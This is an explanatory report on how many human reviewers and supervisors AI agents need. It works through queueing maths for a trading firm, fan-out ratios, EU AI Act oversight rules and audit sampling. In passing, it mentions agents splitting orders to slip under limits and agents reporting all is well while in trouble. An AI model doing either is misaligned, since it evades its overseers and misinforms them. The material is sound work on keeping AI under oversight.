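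With one reviewer and 120 escalations, the load ratio of 0.9 that looked comfortable earlier means an average wait of 36 minutes in the long run. A single session that starts with an empty queue is too short to reach that average, but the typical wait would still be about 15 minutes.

The formula gives the number of reviewers needed at their desks, but each person has only 5 usable hours in a 6.5-hour session. It therefore takes three people to keep two desks occupied and four to keep three occupied.

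The reviewers should also share one queue. If the firm instead gave each of two reviewers five agents to look after, the average wait would rise from 1.5 to 4.1 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while the other had a backlog. But reviewers who share a queue get to know each agent less well.

### Comparing the delay with the reversal window

When an alert reveals a bad trade, the wait for a reviewer, the 3-minute review and the 30-second reversal must all fit inside the reversal window, which is 4.9 minutes for a $100,000 trade. These steps take an average of 5.0 minutes with two reviewers, which is slightly too long, and 3.7 minutes with three.

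The average hides the longest waits. The share of escalations that wait longer than a time t is:

P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

A $100,000 trade can wait about 1.4 minutes before there is too little time left to review and reverse it. With two reviewers, 28% of escalations wait longer than that, compared with about 5% with three.

Hiring more reviewers can shorten the time a trade waits for review, but not the time the review takes. Even if a reviewer were always free, the firm would need 3.5 minutes to review and reverse a trade, so the largest trades would still need approval in advance.

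With prior approval, no trade has to be reversed, but the price can move while the order waits. With the volatility assumed earlier, the typical movement on a $150,000 trade is about $320 with two reviewers and $270 with three. It would still be $260 if the review started immediately, so most of the risk comes from the 3-minute review itself. The price can also move in the firm's favour.

When no reviewer answers in time, Besanson's SARC framework requires the software to refuse the action. In his purchasing example, any order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager, and the software refuses it if the manager hasn't answered by then. If the software allowed unanswered requests, the human check would disappear whenever reviewers were busiest.

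Suppose the trading firm refuses any order that waits more than five minutes for a reviewer. With two reviewers, it would refuse about one in ten, or up to 15 orders a session. With three, it would refuse about one a session. A firm that refuses many good orders this way has too few reviewers or is escalating too much.

Refusing an order can also cause losses. If an agent tries to sell a share whose price is falling, refusal leaves the firm holding the share. The firm could make an exception for orders that only reduce its holdings, though this departs from Besanson's rule. An alert comes after the trade has gone through, so it is too late to refuse the order. The closest equivalent is to pause the agent until somebody has looked at the trade.

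The firm also needs to limit resubmissions. Under SARC, an unanswered request ends the agent's run, but after a person's refusal the agent can make a new plan and try again. Without a limit, a reviewer with a long queue would have to refuse the same order repeatedly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar problem in software systems, where unrestricted retries add work when a system is least able to handle it.

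### When escalations arrive together

The Erlang C formula assumes that escalations arrive independently at a steady average rate. Trading agents may badly violate that assumption because they read the same prices and follow similar limits. A sudden market fall could push ten plans outside their price ranges at once.

If a fall in share prices causes each of the ten agents to escalate four trades within a few minutes, two reviewers would need an hour to clear all 40, and three would need 40 minutes, even if nothing else arrived. Most of the trades would miss a five-minute deadline. Employing 40 reviewers for such occasions would be impractical, so the harness should group escalations that have the same cause. A reviewer can then make one decision for the group, such as whether all ten agents should stop buying shares in chip makers. The reviewer should prioritize any remaining cases by possible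 loss and time left rather than order of arrival.

Smaller peaks also cause delays. If escalations doubled to 46 an hour, two reviewers would fall behind, and with three the average wait would rise from 13 seconds to 2.6 minutes. To find its own peaks, the firm should run the escalation rules on its records of past volatile sessions.

The formula also assumes that review times vary widely around their 3-minute average. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the waits would be about half as long, so the formula may overestimate them. But reviewers may slow down as they tire, which could make the formula underestimate waits by a larger amount. If the average review took 3.5 minutes, the wait with two reviewers would nearly double, from 1.5 minutes to 2.9.

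If reviewers rush when the queue grows, wait times will look good, so the firm should be suspicious when the queue clears unusually quickly during a busy hour.

### What one company did when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when output grows faster than review capacity. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

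The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept up their earlier scrutiny, their commented reviews should have increased with the load, though some of the approvals without a comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it did not show this change in review.

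The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews might have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have made up for them. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The results are even less reassuring for a trading firm, which often can't reverse a mistake weeks later.

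This was one company, with no limit on its spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same as before coding agents became available. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among a group termed "fleet operators" in the study, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors. The results suggest that the loss of review is concentrated among certain contributors, which a company-wide average could hide.

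He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can skip human approval, and tracking the code that people no longer review.

### Setting a load ratio

Because queues form even below a load ratio of 1, urgent work needs a lower target. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that systems of several agents can fail. To act before that happens, the firm needs to work out in advance how much load its reviewers can take:

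1. Count the reviews demanded in each hour of past sessions, including volatile ones. Include alerts, plans, resubmitted orders and seeded tests.
2. Measure how long a careful review takes, and use seeded tests to check the catch rate. If it drops after a certain number of reviews in a day, treat that number as the reviewer's capacity.
3. Take the shortest reversal window that the firm relies on, and subtract the time needed to review and reverse a trade. The remainder is the longest acceptable wait.
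4. Decide what share of escalations may wait longer than that. Find the number of reviewers who must be at their desks to achieve it, then add enough people to cover breaks.
5. Divide the reviews demanded by the careful reviews that this staff can do. The result is the target load ratio.

The trading firm has 150 escalations a session and adds five seeded tests, making 155 reviews. Its longest acceptable wait is 1.4 minutes, and it lets no more than one escalation in ten exceed this. Two reviewers at their desks are too few but three are enough, so the firm needs four people to keep three at their desks. The four can do 400 careful reviews a session, which gives a target load ratio of about 0.4.

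The firm then checks the ratio every hour, counting only the reviewers at their desks. With three reviewers, more than one escalation in ten waits too long once the ratio reaches about 0.5, so the firm should then call in another reviewer or slow its agents.

A target of 0.4 means reviewers spend more than half of their time without a case to review. This spare time keeps waits short, though a manager may see it as a reason to cut the team. Reviewers can use it for work they can drop immediately, such as auditing completed trades.

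Other firms should not copy the utilisation of 0.4. A larger team can work at a higher utilisation because busy and quiet moments even out. If the firm had ten times as many escalations, it could keep the average wait at 13 seconds with 15 reviewers at their desks, at a utilisation of 0.77, instead of the 30 it would need at 0.4. Work without a short deadline, such as reviewing plans the evening before, also allows a utilisation closer to 1.

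### When the load ratio exceeds 1

The firm can slow its agents within seconds. For example, the harness can stop an agent from proposing another trade that needs review while its last one is still waiting. This costs the firm the profit on trades that the agents miss.

Slowing the agents just enough that cases arrive as fast as reviewers can handle them won't clear the queue. If one of two reviewers goes home ill, the firm would have to cut escalations from 150 a session to about 43 to keep the average wait at 1.5 minutes. This is because two reviewers who share a queue can handle over three times as many cases as one can with the same wait.

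If the overload keeps returning, the firm should narrow the agents' powers, starting with the kinds of trade that take the most review time for the least profit. Besanson also suggests telling agents their limits, so that they plan fewer actions that would break them. The firm would still need its running totals, in case agents split orders to stay below the limits. He argues that halving escalations can help a nearly saturated queue more than hiring. At the trading firm, with two reviewers and a 7% escalation rate, either halving escalations or adding a third reviewer would cut the average wait from 5.6 minutes to about 36 seconds.

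Adding staff preserves the agents' speed and powers but takes the longest. A new reviewer has to learn the work and reach an adequate catch rate on seeded tests before the firm counts them toward its review capacity.

The firm could also get the ratio below 1 by escalating fewer trades or allowing less time for each review, but neither change would make the trades safer. The firm should raise an escalation threshold only when its audits show that the trades it would no longer escalate rarely do serious harm.

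Whoever runs the review desk should have the authority to slow the agents without asking the managers whose trades would suffer. Another escalation would arrive about every two and a half minutes while that person waited for permission.

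## Setting the number of agents per supervisor

The trading firm runs ten agents with three reviewers at their desks, a supervision ratio of 3.3 agents per person. It based that ratio on the number of trades waiting for review, but many people who supervise agents have no queue of work to review. A developer running several coding agents, for example, has to decide when to look at each one. Robotics researchers have studied this problem since the early 2000s, because they wanted one person to be able to run a team of robots.

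### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from the share of a person's attention that each robot demands. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it in this form:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

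Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to that level. The 1 stands for the robot the person is currently dealing with.

Suppose a developer can leave a coding agent alone for 20 minutes, and each check takes 4 minutes. The developer can check five other agents before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six.

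At the trading firm, each agent escalates 15 trades a session, or one every 26 minutes. Reviewing a trade takes 3 minutes, which leaves 23 minutes of neglect time and gives a fan-out of 8.7. That many agents would escalate 130 trades, and reviewing them would take all 390 minutes of the session. Fan-out is therefore the number of agents that keeps a supervisor busy every minute, with a load ratio of 1 before any breaks. Crandall and colleagues call it an upper bound.

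The fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance, since a higher standard shortens the neglect time. Suppose the firm dropped its approvals and alerts and relied on a supervisor to spot bad trades by watching. A $100,000 trade can wait only 1.4 minutes for a review, so the supervisor could look away for no longer than that. The fan-out would be 1.4 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 1.5, so one person could watch only one of these agents, compared with eight when the person only has to answer their questions.

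For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If one of the developer's coding agents can be left for only 8 minutes, there is time to check just two others in between, and the maximum falls from six agents to three. (Checking the demanding agent twice as often as the rest would allow five, but only on a perfect schedule.)

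### Measured fan-out

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could manage in a simulated search. Participants guided robots through a maze by dragging each one's destination around a screen. They had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. Some early volunteers put in little effort, so later participants raced each other for prize money.

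Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around them. With the planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 in the original maze when a lower-resolution screen forced people to scroll. The number changed with the robot, the task and the screen, so a ratio that works for an agent may fail for the same agent on harder work. Planning made less difference in *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, where the fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate at once) was 2.3 for a robot that could plan and 1.7 for one that couldn't.

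Fan-out also fell when Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots. Participants kept 0.9 robots moving instead of 2.5, because faster robots ran into obstacles sooner. Faster coding agents could have the same effect. If an agent does 20 minutes of work in 10 and each check still takes 4 minutes, fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5.

Unlike agents, the maze robots stopped when they were stuck. A coding agent can keep working on the wrong problem, and a count of active agents would include it as a success. Olsen and Wood acknowledge that progress is harder to measure in more intelligent robots.

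They also found neglect time hard to estimate. They first gave a robot a random destination and timed how long it ran before getting stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave the robot alone, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead and gave shorter trips to robots they didn't trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long a person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common models of fan-out both overestimate it.

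A developer who checks an agent every 10 minutes when it could run for 20 supervises fewer agents than they could, but checking too rarely is worse. If the developer left each agent for 40 minutes, the calculated fan-out would be 11, but each agent would spend half its time below the acceptable standard.

### Switching, waiting and unnoticed problems

Olsen and Wood divide the time a check takes into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer when there are more robots. If the developer needs an extra minute to remember what each coding agent was doing, a check takes 5 minutes instead of 4, and the fan-out drops from six to five.

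Agents also need attention at uneven intervals, so some have to wait. The next table adapts the queueing calculation used for the reviewers to a small, fixed group of coding agents. Each agent runs for 20 minutes on average, then needs a check that takes 5 minutes on average. Both times vary randomly.

| Coding agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|
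| 2 | 38% | 1.0 minute |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes |
| 6 | 88% | 9.0 minutes |

The sixth agent adds only about a third of an agent's worth of running time, because all six spend longer waiting. It also leaves the developer with little spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the developer should run no more than four agents.

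These waits assume that the developer knows when an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula, including the time before anyone notices a problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They tested it with 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem. Problems waited 35 seconds in the queue on average, but 264 seconds when the participant hadn't realised that a drone needed attention. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

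More automation did not remove the delays. In one version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%. In another, the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but participants fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and the researchers warn against applying them to other settings. If they did apply to the developer's original estimate of six, they would reduce it to between two and four.

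Unnoticed problems may be more common with AI agents than with drones, because an agent in trouble can report that everything is going well. Problems may also go unnoticed because AI models tend to follow instructions and please the person giving them, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). An agent may therefore be less likely than a human employee to challenge a bad request.

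Several agents can also fail at once from a common cause. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites reviews of large deployments which warn that this may happen to agents built on the same model. Suppose a faulty test server stops all six coding agents at once. At 5 minutes per check, the last one waits 25 minutes. For coding agents, that is mostly lost time. At the trading firm, if two agents each made a bad $100,000 trade at the same moment, one supervisor would finish reversing the first after 3.5 minutes and the second after 7, but the reversal window closes after 4.9. The supervisor therefore needs a control that pauses every agent at once, and whoever sets the ratio should assume that it will sometimes be needed.

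### Ratios for cars, drones and robot teams

Companies and regulators have already given figures for how many vehicles or robots one person supervises. The figures range from 1 to more than 100, largely because the supervisor's job varies so much.

In February 2026, the US robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026), or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants advise the cars but don't drive them, and only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

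The ratio of 43 cars per assistant counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked, charging or under repair, so it doesn't measure how many cars an assistant handles at once. If a third of the fleet were off the road, the ratio would be 29. Waymo gave the fleet size as context, not as a measured limit. Its weekly total of over 400,000 rides works out at about 34 rides for each hour that an assistant is on duty, but the workload depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to answer.

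In November 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. If a car needs help 4% of the time, the fan-out is 25, and at 2% it is 50. Cruise had fewer cars per assistant than either figure, which would have kept assistants busy between 30% and 80% of the time. These figures don't measure how good the assistants' answers were.

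Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless cars, according to Human Progress, out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened the requirement. Because the ratio was meant partly to protect jobs, it is poor evidence of how many cars one person can supervise.

In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles and found a "patchwork of safety practices" in remote assistance. The office argues that standards for remote assistance should depend on how autonomous the vehicle is. A car with nobody inside needs far stricter safeguards than one with a safety driver at the wheel, who can act immediately.

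Under Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, a person may not fly more than one small commercial drone at a time without a waiver. To get a waiver, an applicant has to satisfy the agency that the operation would be safe. The limit is a cautious starting point for people who directly control an aircraft, and doesn't imply that the agency measured pilots' capacity and found it to be one.

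At the other extreme, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a field exercise held at a US Army urban training site under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One commander at a time directed a mixed swarm of ground and air vehicles. Commanders rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes, and an algorithm estimated their workload from body sensors.

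The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commanders completed their missions. According to Oregon State University (2024), where Adams works, each overload lasted only a few minutes. ZME Science reported that the overloads usually came from having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, more than from the number of robots. This fits the fan-out formula, which implies that a hundred robots that rarely need a decision can be easier to supervise than five that constantly need one.

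Completing a mission is a weak test of supervision, however, because it doesn't show what the commander missed. A few minutes of overload would also matter more at the trading firm, where an alert about a $100,000 trade can wait only 1.4 minutes.

A ratio of 100 to one can also leave out other people who make it possible. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from another project in the same DARPA programme, describes a team with five roles. The commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly. An operator turned the plan into tactics, and the other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and support staff. A firm that counted only the commander would badly underestimate the cost of running the swarm.

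| Setting | Machines per person | What the person does | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small US drones | 1 without a waiver | Flies the drone | Cautious default, with exceptions for approved operations |
| Driverless cars in China under the earlier rule | About 3 | Stands by as a remote safety operator | Traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Helps when a car needs it | The company's staffing level |
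| Waymo, 2026 | About 43 in the fleet | Gives advice; a special team can move a stopped car | Total fleet divided by staff on duty |
| DARPA exercise | About 100 | Gives the swarm missions and tactics | Completed missions, despite frequent overload |

The robotaxi assistants are the closest comparison for people supervising a trading agent that asks before large trades. But a robotaxi can often stop and wait for advice, whereas a share's price keeps changing while the trading agent waits.

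### Ratios for AI agents

Microsoft's annual report on work, *2025: The Year the Frontier Firm Is Born*, proposed the "human-agent ratio" as a new business measure in April 2025. It asked companies to consider how many agents each role or task needs and how many people should guide them, but it did not recommend a number. The human-agent ratio is broader than the supervision ratio because it covers the best mix of people and agents for getting work done as well as the limits of oversight.

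Tomašev and colleagues start from span of control, the management research term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too high an error rate, but they don't give a number. Research on human organisations suggests that the best span depends on the goal, the field and the relative importance of cost and reliability. Critical tasks may justify closer, more expensive supervision than routine ones.

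A firm shouldn't assume that one person can safely supervise as many agents as employees. A manager with eight employees relies on them to use judgement, remember past mistakes and raise concerns. Eight copies of the same agent may share a blind spot and all fail to report it. They can also produce far more work in a day than eight people.

There is little direct evidence about people supervising AI agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They concluded that when agents delegate work to other agents, the supervisor has more to follow and less time to intervene. But they left open how to show that people can supervise such systems, partly because this requires experiments with human participants. In coding, the decline in human review among the "fleet operators"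 described earlier is suggestive, but it measures how much work people reviewed, not how many agents they could supervise.

Delegation also makes agents harder to count. If a coding agent starts five helpers and combines their results, the developer could report supervising one agent or six. Oversight depends on how many decisions and results come back to the developer, and on whether the first agent can be trusted to notice its helpers' mistakes. A firm should state whether its ratio includes the helpers.

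In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. This figure isn't a supervision ratio because it doesn't include the number of people responsible for those agents. The average would be 30 agents per person if 1,000 people were responsible, but only 10 if 3,000 were.

Even with the right number of people, the ratio would give only the average number of agents per person. One employee might start hundreds of agents overnight and read one summary in the morning, while another watched two agents closely all day. The average also shows how many agents people ran, which may be more than they could supervise well. To find that limit, Anthropic would have to measure how many harmful actions the responsible people caught and how quickly they responded.

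### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of a problem;
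- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a general ratio. The only number in Article 14 applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule sets a minimum number of people per decision and doesn't limit how many systems one person can supervise.

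An organisation could still breach the Act by making one person responsible for so many agents that problems go unnoticed until it is too late to intervene, because it would then be hard to argue that the oversight was effective. Telukunta and colleagues propose testing whether people's capacity to respond, multiplied by the help their tools provide, at least matches the variety of things the agents can do at peak times. The principle is sensible, but a firm would first have to find a way to count variety, whereas it can already count escalations, minutes and missed problems.

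These duties don't apply yet. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Securities trading is not on the list, so if the trading firm operated in the EU, Article 14 would probably not cover its agents, but the separate rules on algorithmic trading would.

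### Raising the ratio by trial

Neither the law nor the research gives a number that a firm can copy, so each firm has to find its own. Olsen and Goodrich describe one method, which is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. But performance usually means output, and a supervisor who starts approving everything can keep output rising long after they have stopped catching most errors. The firm should therefore stop adding agents when supervision gets worse, even if the agents are still getting more done.

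Spare capacity may also be worth keeping. In a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, the results suggested that people who supervise robots together may be more effective when they work below their maximum. The trading firm can run its trial as follows:

1. Write down what supervisors must do, which agents count towards the ratio, the lowest acceptable catch rate and the longest acceptable wait.
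2. Start well below the fan-out. For agents with a fan-out of 8.7, two per supervisor is a cautious start.
3. At each step, measure the catch rate with seeded tests and record how long escalations wait. Include some busy sessions, and rehearse a failure that affects several agents at once.
4. If both measures stay within their limits, add one agent per supervisor. Keep the model version, the agents' limits and the reviewers' screens the same, so that any change in the results is more likely to come from the ratio.
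5. If either measure gets worse, go back one step and see whether it recovers.

Suppose three supervisors share a queue, and the firm lets at most 10% of escalations wait longer than 1.4 minutes. The waits in the next table come from the queueing formula, and the test results are invented.

| Agents per supervisor | Total agents | Escalations that wait too long | Seeded tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
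| 2 | 6 | 1% | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| 3 | 9 | 4% | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| 4 | 12 | 9% | 48 of 80 (60%) |

When each supervisor oversees four agents, waits are still within the limit, but supervisors miss twice as many bad trades as they did with three. If the firm had measured only response time, it would have gone on to five. It should return to three, which means either having four supervisors at their desks for its ten agents or switching one agent off.

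At five seeded tests a session, the 80 tests at each step take 16 sessions, so the three steps take almost ten weeks. Eighty tests give the firm about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 70% equally reliably would take about 290 tests, or 58 sessions, at each step. The trial may therefore miss a moderate decline, which is a reason to settle slightly below the highest ratio that passes.

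Starting with few agents also carries a risk. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose track of what is happening through boredom as well as overload, so a supervisor with two quiet agents might miss problems that a busier supervisor would catch. If the catch rate improves when the firm adds a third agent, the reason may be that the supervisor is less bored or has had more practice.

Returning to three agents per supervisor helps show whether the ratio caused the drop in the catch rate. If the rate recovers to about 80%, the fourth agent was probably the problem. If it stays at 60%, the firm should look for something else that changed during the trial, such as a more volatile market or a new type of trade, and deal with that before trying four again.

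## Auditing the actions nobody approved

Most agent actions never reach a person, however many agents each supervisor has. The trading firm escalates about 150 of its 3,000 trades a session, so nobody at the firm has looked at the other 2,850. An automated reviewer may have checked them, but it misses some bad trades, and only an audit gives a person a chance to find those.

Auditors can see patterns that aren't visible in any single trade. Suppose the agents regularly buy at prices 0.05% higher than they could have got by waiting a few seconds. On a $15,000 trade that costs $7.50, and no reviewer would refuse the trade over it. Over a session of 2,850 such trades, the loss is about $21,000, which adds up to more than $5 million a year.

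Once the firm knows about a problem like this, it can change the agents' instructions and compensate any clients who lost money. Audits may also deter careless configuration. Managers will probably be more careful about giving an agent wider permissions than it needs if an auditor can trace a bad trade back to those permissions. For that to work, managers have to hear what the auditors found.

An audit can't undo a final loss, so the firm relies on audits alone only for trades whose losses it could bear. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agents' failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene.

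### The chance of finding a bad trade

If a share p of all trades is bad and an auditor checks n trades chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad trade is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one trade is fine, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n are.

Suppose 1% of one agent's 300 daily trades are wrong, or three a day. An auditor who checks 20 of them each day finds a bad one on about 18% of days. Over 20 days, or 400 checks, the auditor has about a 98% chance of finding at least one.

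These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors recognise only half, the formula uses half of p.

| Share of errors that auditors recognise | 20 checks (1 day) | 100 checks (5 days) | 400 checks (20 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| Half | 10% | 39% | 87% |

An auditor may find the fault too late. An auditor who recognises every error they see takes 5.5 days on average to find the first one, and by then the agent has made more than 16 bad trades. An auditor who recognises half of them takes 10.5 days, by which time the agent has made more than 31.

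The formula does not include the total number of trades, so twenty random checks are about as likely to expose a 1% error rate among 3,000 daily trades as among 300. A firm with ten times as many trades therefore doesn't need ten times as many checks to find a common fault, but it makes 30 bad trades a day instead of three until it does. A fault in only one of the ten agents is much harder to find. If 1% of that agent's trades are wrong and the others make no mistakes, the overall error rate is 0.1%, and 400 checks have only a 33% chance of finding an error.

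The harness should choose the trades at random. An auditor who always read the first 20 trades of the day would never find an error that occurs only in the last hour. Auditors can also check anything that looks odd, but the firm should count those checks separately because the formula doesn't apply to them.

Auditors also need to judge each trade by the information available to the agent at the time. A trade's profit or loss doesn't always reflect whether it was sensible, so the screen should hide the result until the auditor has judged the trade.

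### When an audit finds nothing

A clean audit is weaker evidence than it looks. If 1% of trades were bad, the chance of checking 300 and finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds nothing in 300 checks can therefore rule out error rates much above 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks without an error

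At the trading firm, an error rate of 1% would mean 30 bad trades a session. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 checks that found no errors, which would take 30 sessions at 100 checks a session. If auditors recognise only half of the errors, the highest plausible rate doubles, so 300 checks that found no errors would be consistent with an error rate of 2%.

Small error counts also make trends hard to see. If auditors find four errors in 400 checks, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Finding eight errors in another 400 checks the following month would not be strong evidence that the agents had got worse.

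### Why random samples miss rare disasters

Random checks work for faults that recur, because the auditor needs to find only one example, but they may miss a disaster that happens only once. Suppose that one of the roughly 700,000 unexamined trades in a year breaks the law and leads to a fine large enough to threaten the firm. If auditors check 100 of the 2,850 unexamined trades each session, they have a 3.5% chance of checking that one. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 95% of all trades, which would take 27 reviewers.

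If a firm can describe a disastrous trade in advance, such as an order for a share the law bars it from trading, a hard limit is better than any audit. For other trades, auditors should check every one of the most consequential kind and sample the rest more heavily where the risk is higher.

Risk-weighted samples also help a firm measure how well its auditors detect defects. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains only two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling equal numbers of each kind gives a steadier measure, but the firm must then reweight the results to describe the original mix.

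The trading firm doesn't know in advance which trades are defective, so it can't sort them this way, but it can sort by what the harness records, such as each trade's size and effect on total exposure.

### An audit of 100 trades a day

The firm sets aside 100 reviews a day for its audit, which is one reviewer's full capacity. The team can spread these reviews over the quiet moments between escalations.

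The harness puts each unexamined trade in the first group that fits. The first two groups are the trades that stopped raising alerts once the firm set its hard limits.

| Group | Trades per session | Audited | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes exposure above 80% of a limit | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Made during an unusually fast hour or long run | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Other trades of $20,000 or more | 480 | 20 | 4.2% |
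| Other trades below $20,000 | 2,300 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Seeded tests | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Auditors read the first group on the same day. The firm can no longer reverse those trades cheaply, but it can still reduce a position that has grown too large. The other groups can wait until the next session.

This plan checks only 20 small trades a day, whereas a simple random sample of 100 trades would include about 80. By the formula, 20 sessions of these checks would still have about a 98% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of small trades, if auditors recognised it.

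Because the firm audits risky trades more heavily, it can't simply divide the errors found by the trades checked. It has to estimate the number of errors in each group and add them up:

estimated errors per session = sum over all groups of (trades in the group × errors found ÷ trades audited)

Suppose that the audit produces these results over 20 sessions.

| Group | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors per session |
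|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near an exposure limit | 800 | 16 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Fast hour or long run | 300 | 9 | 3% | 0.9 |
| Other trades of $20,000 or more | 400 | 4 | 1% | 4.8 |
| Other trades below $20,000 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 11.5 |

Auditors found 31 errors in 1,900 trades, or 1.6%. The reweighted estimate is 18 errors in 2,850 trades, or 0.6%. Reporting 1.6% would overstate the error rate by a factor of more than two.

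The lower figure is also uncertain, because almost two-thirds of it is extrapolated from two errors that auditors found among the small trades. The 95% interval for that group runs from about one error a session to about 41. The estimate also leaves out errors that auditors failed to recognise. If they caught 75 of the 100 seeded tests during those 20 sessions, the firm should divide its estimate by 0.75, which raises it to 24 errors a session.

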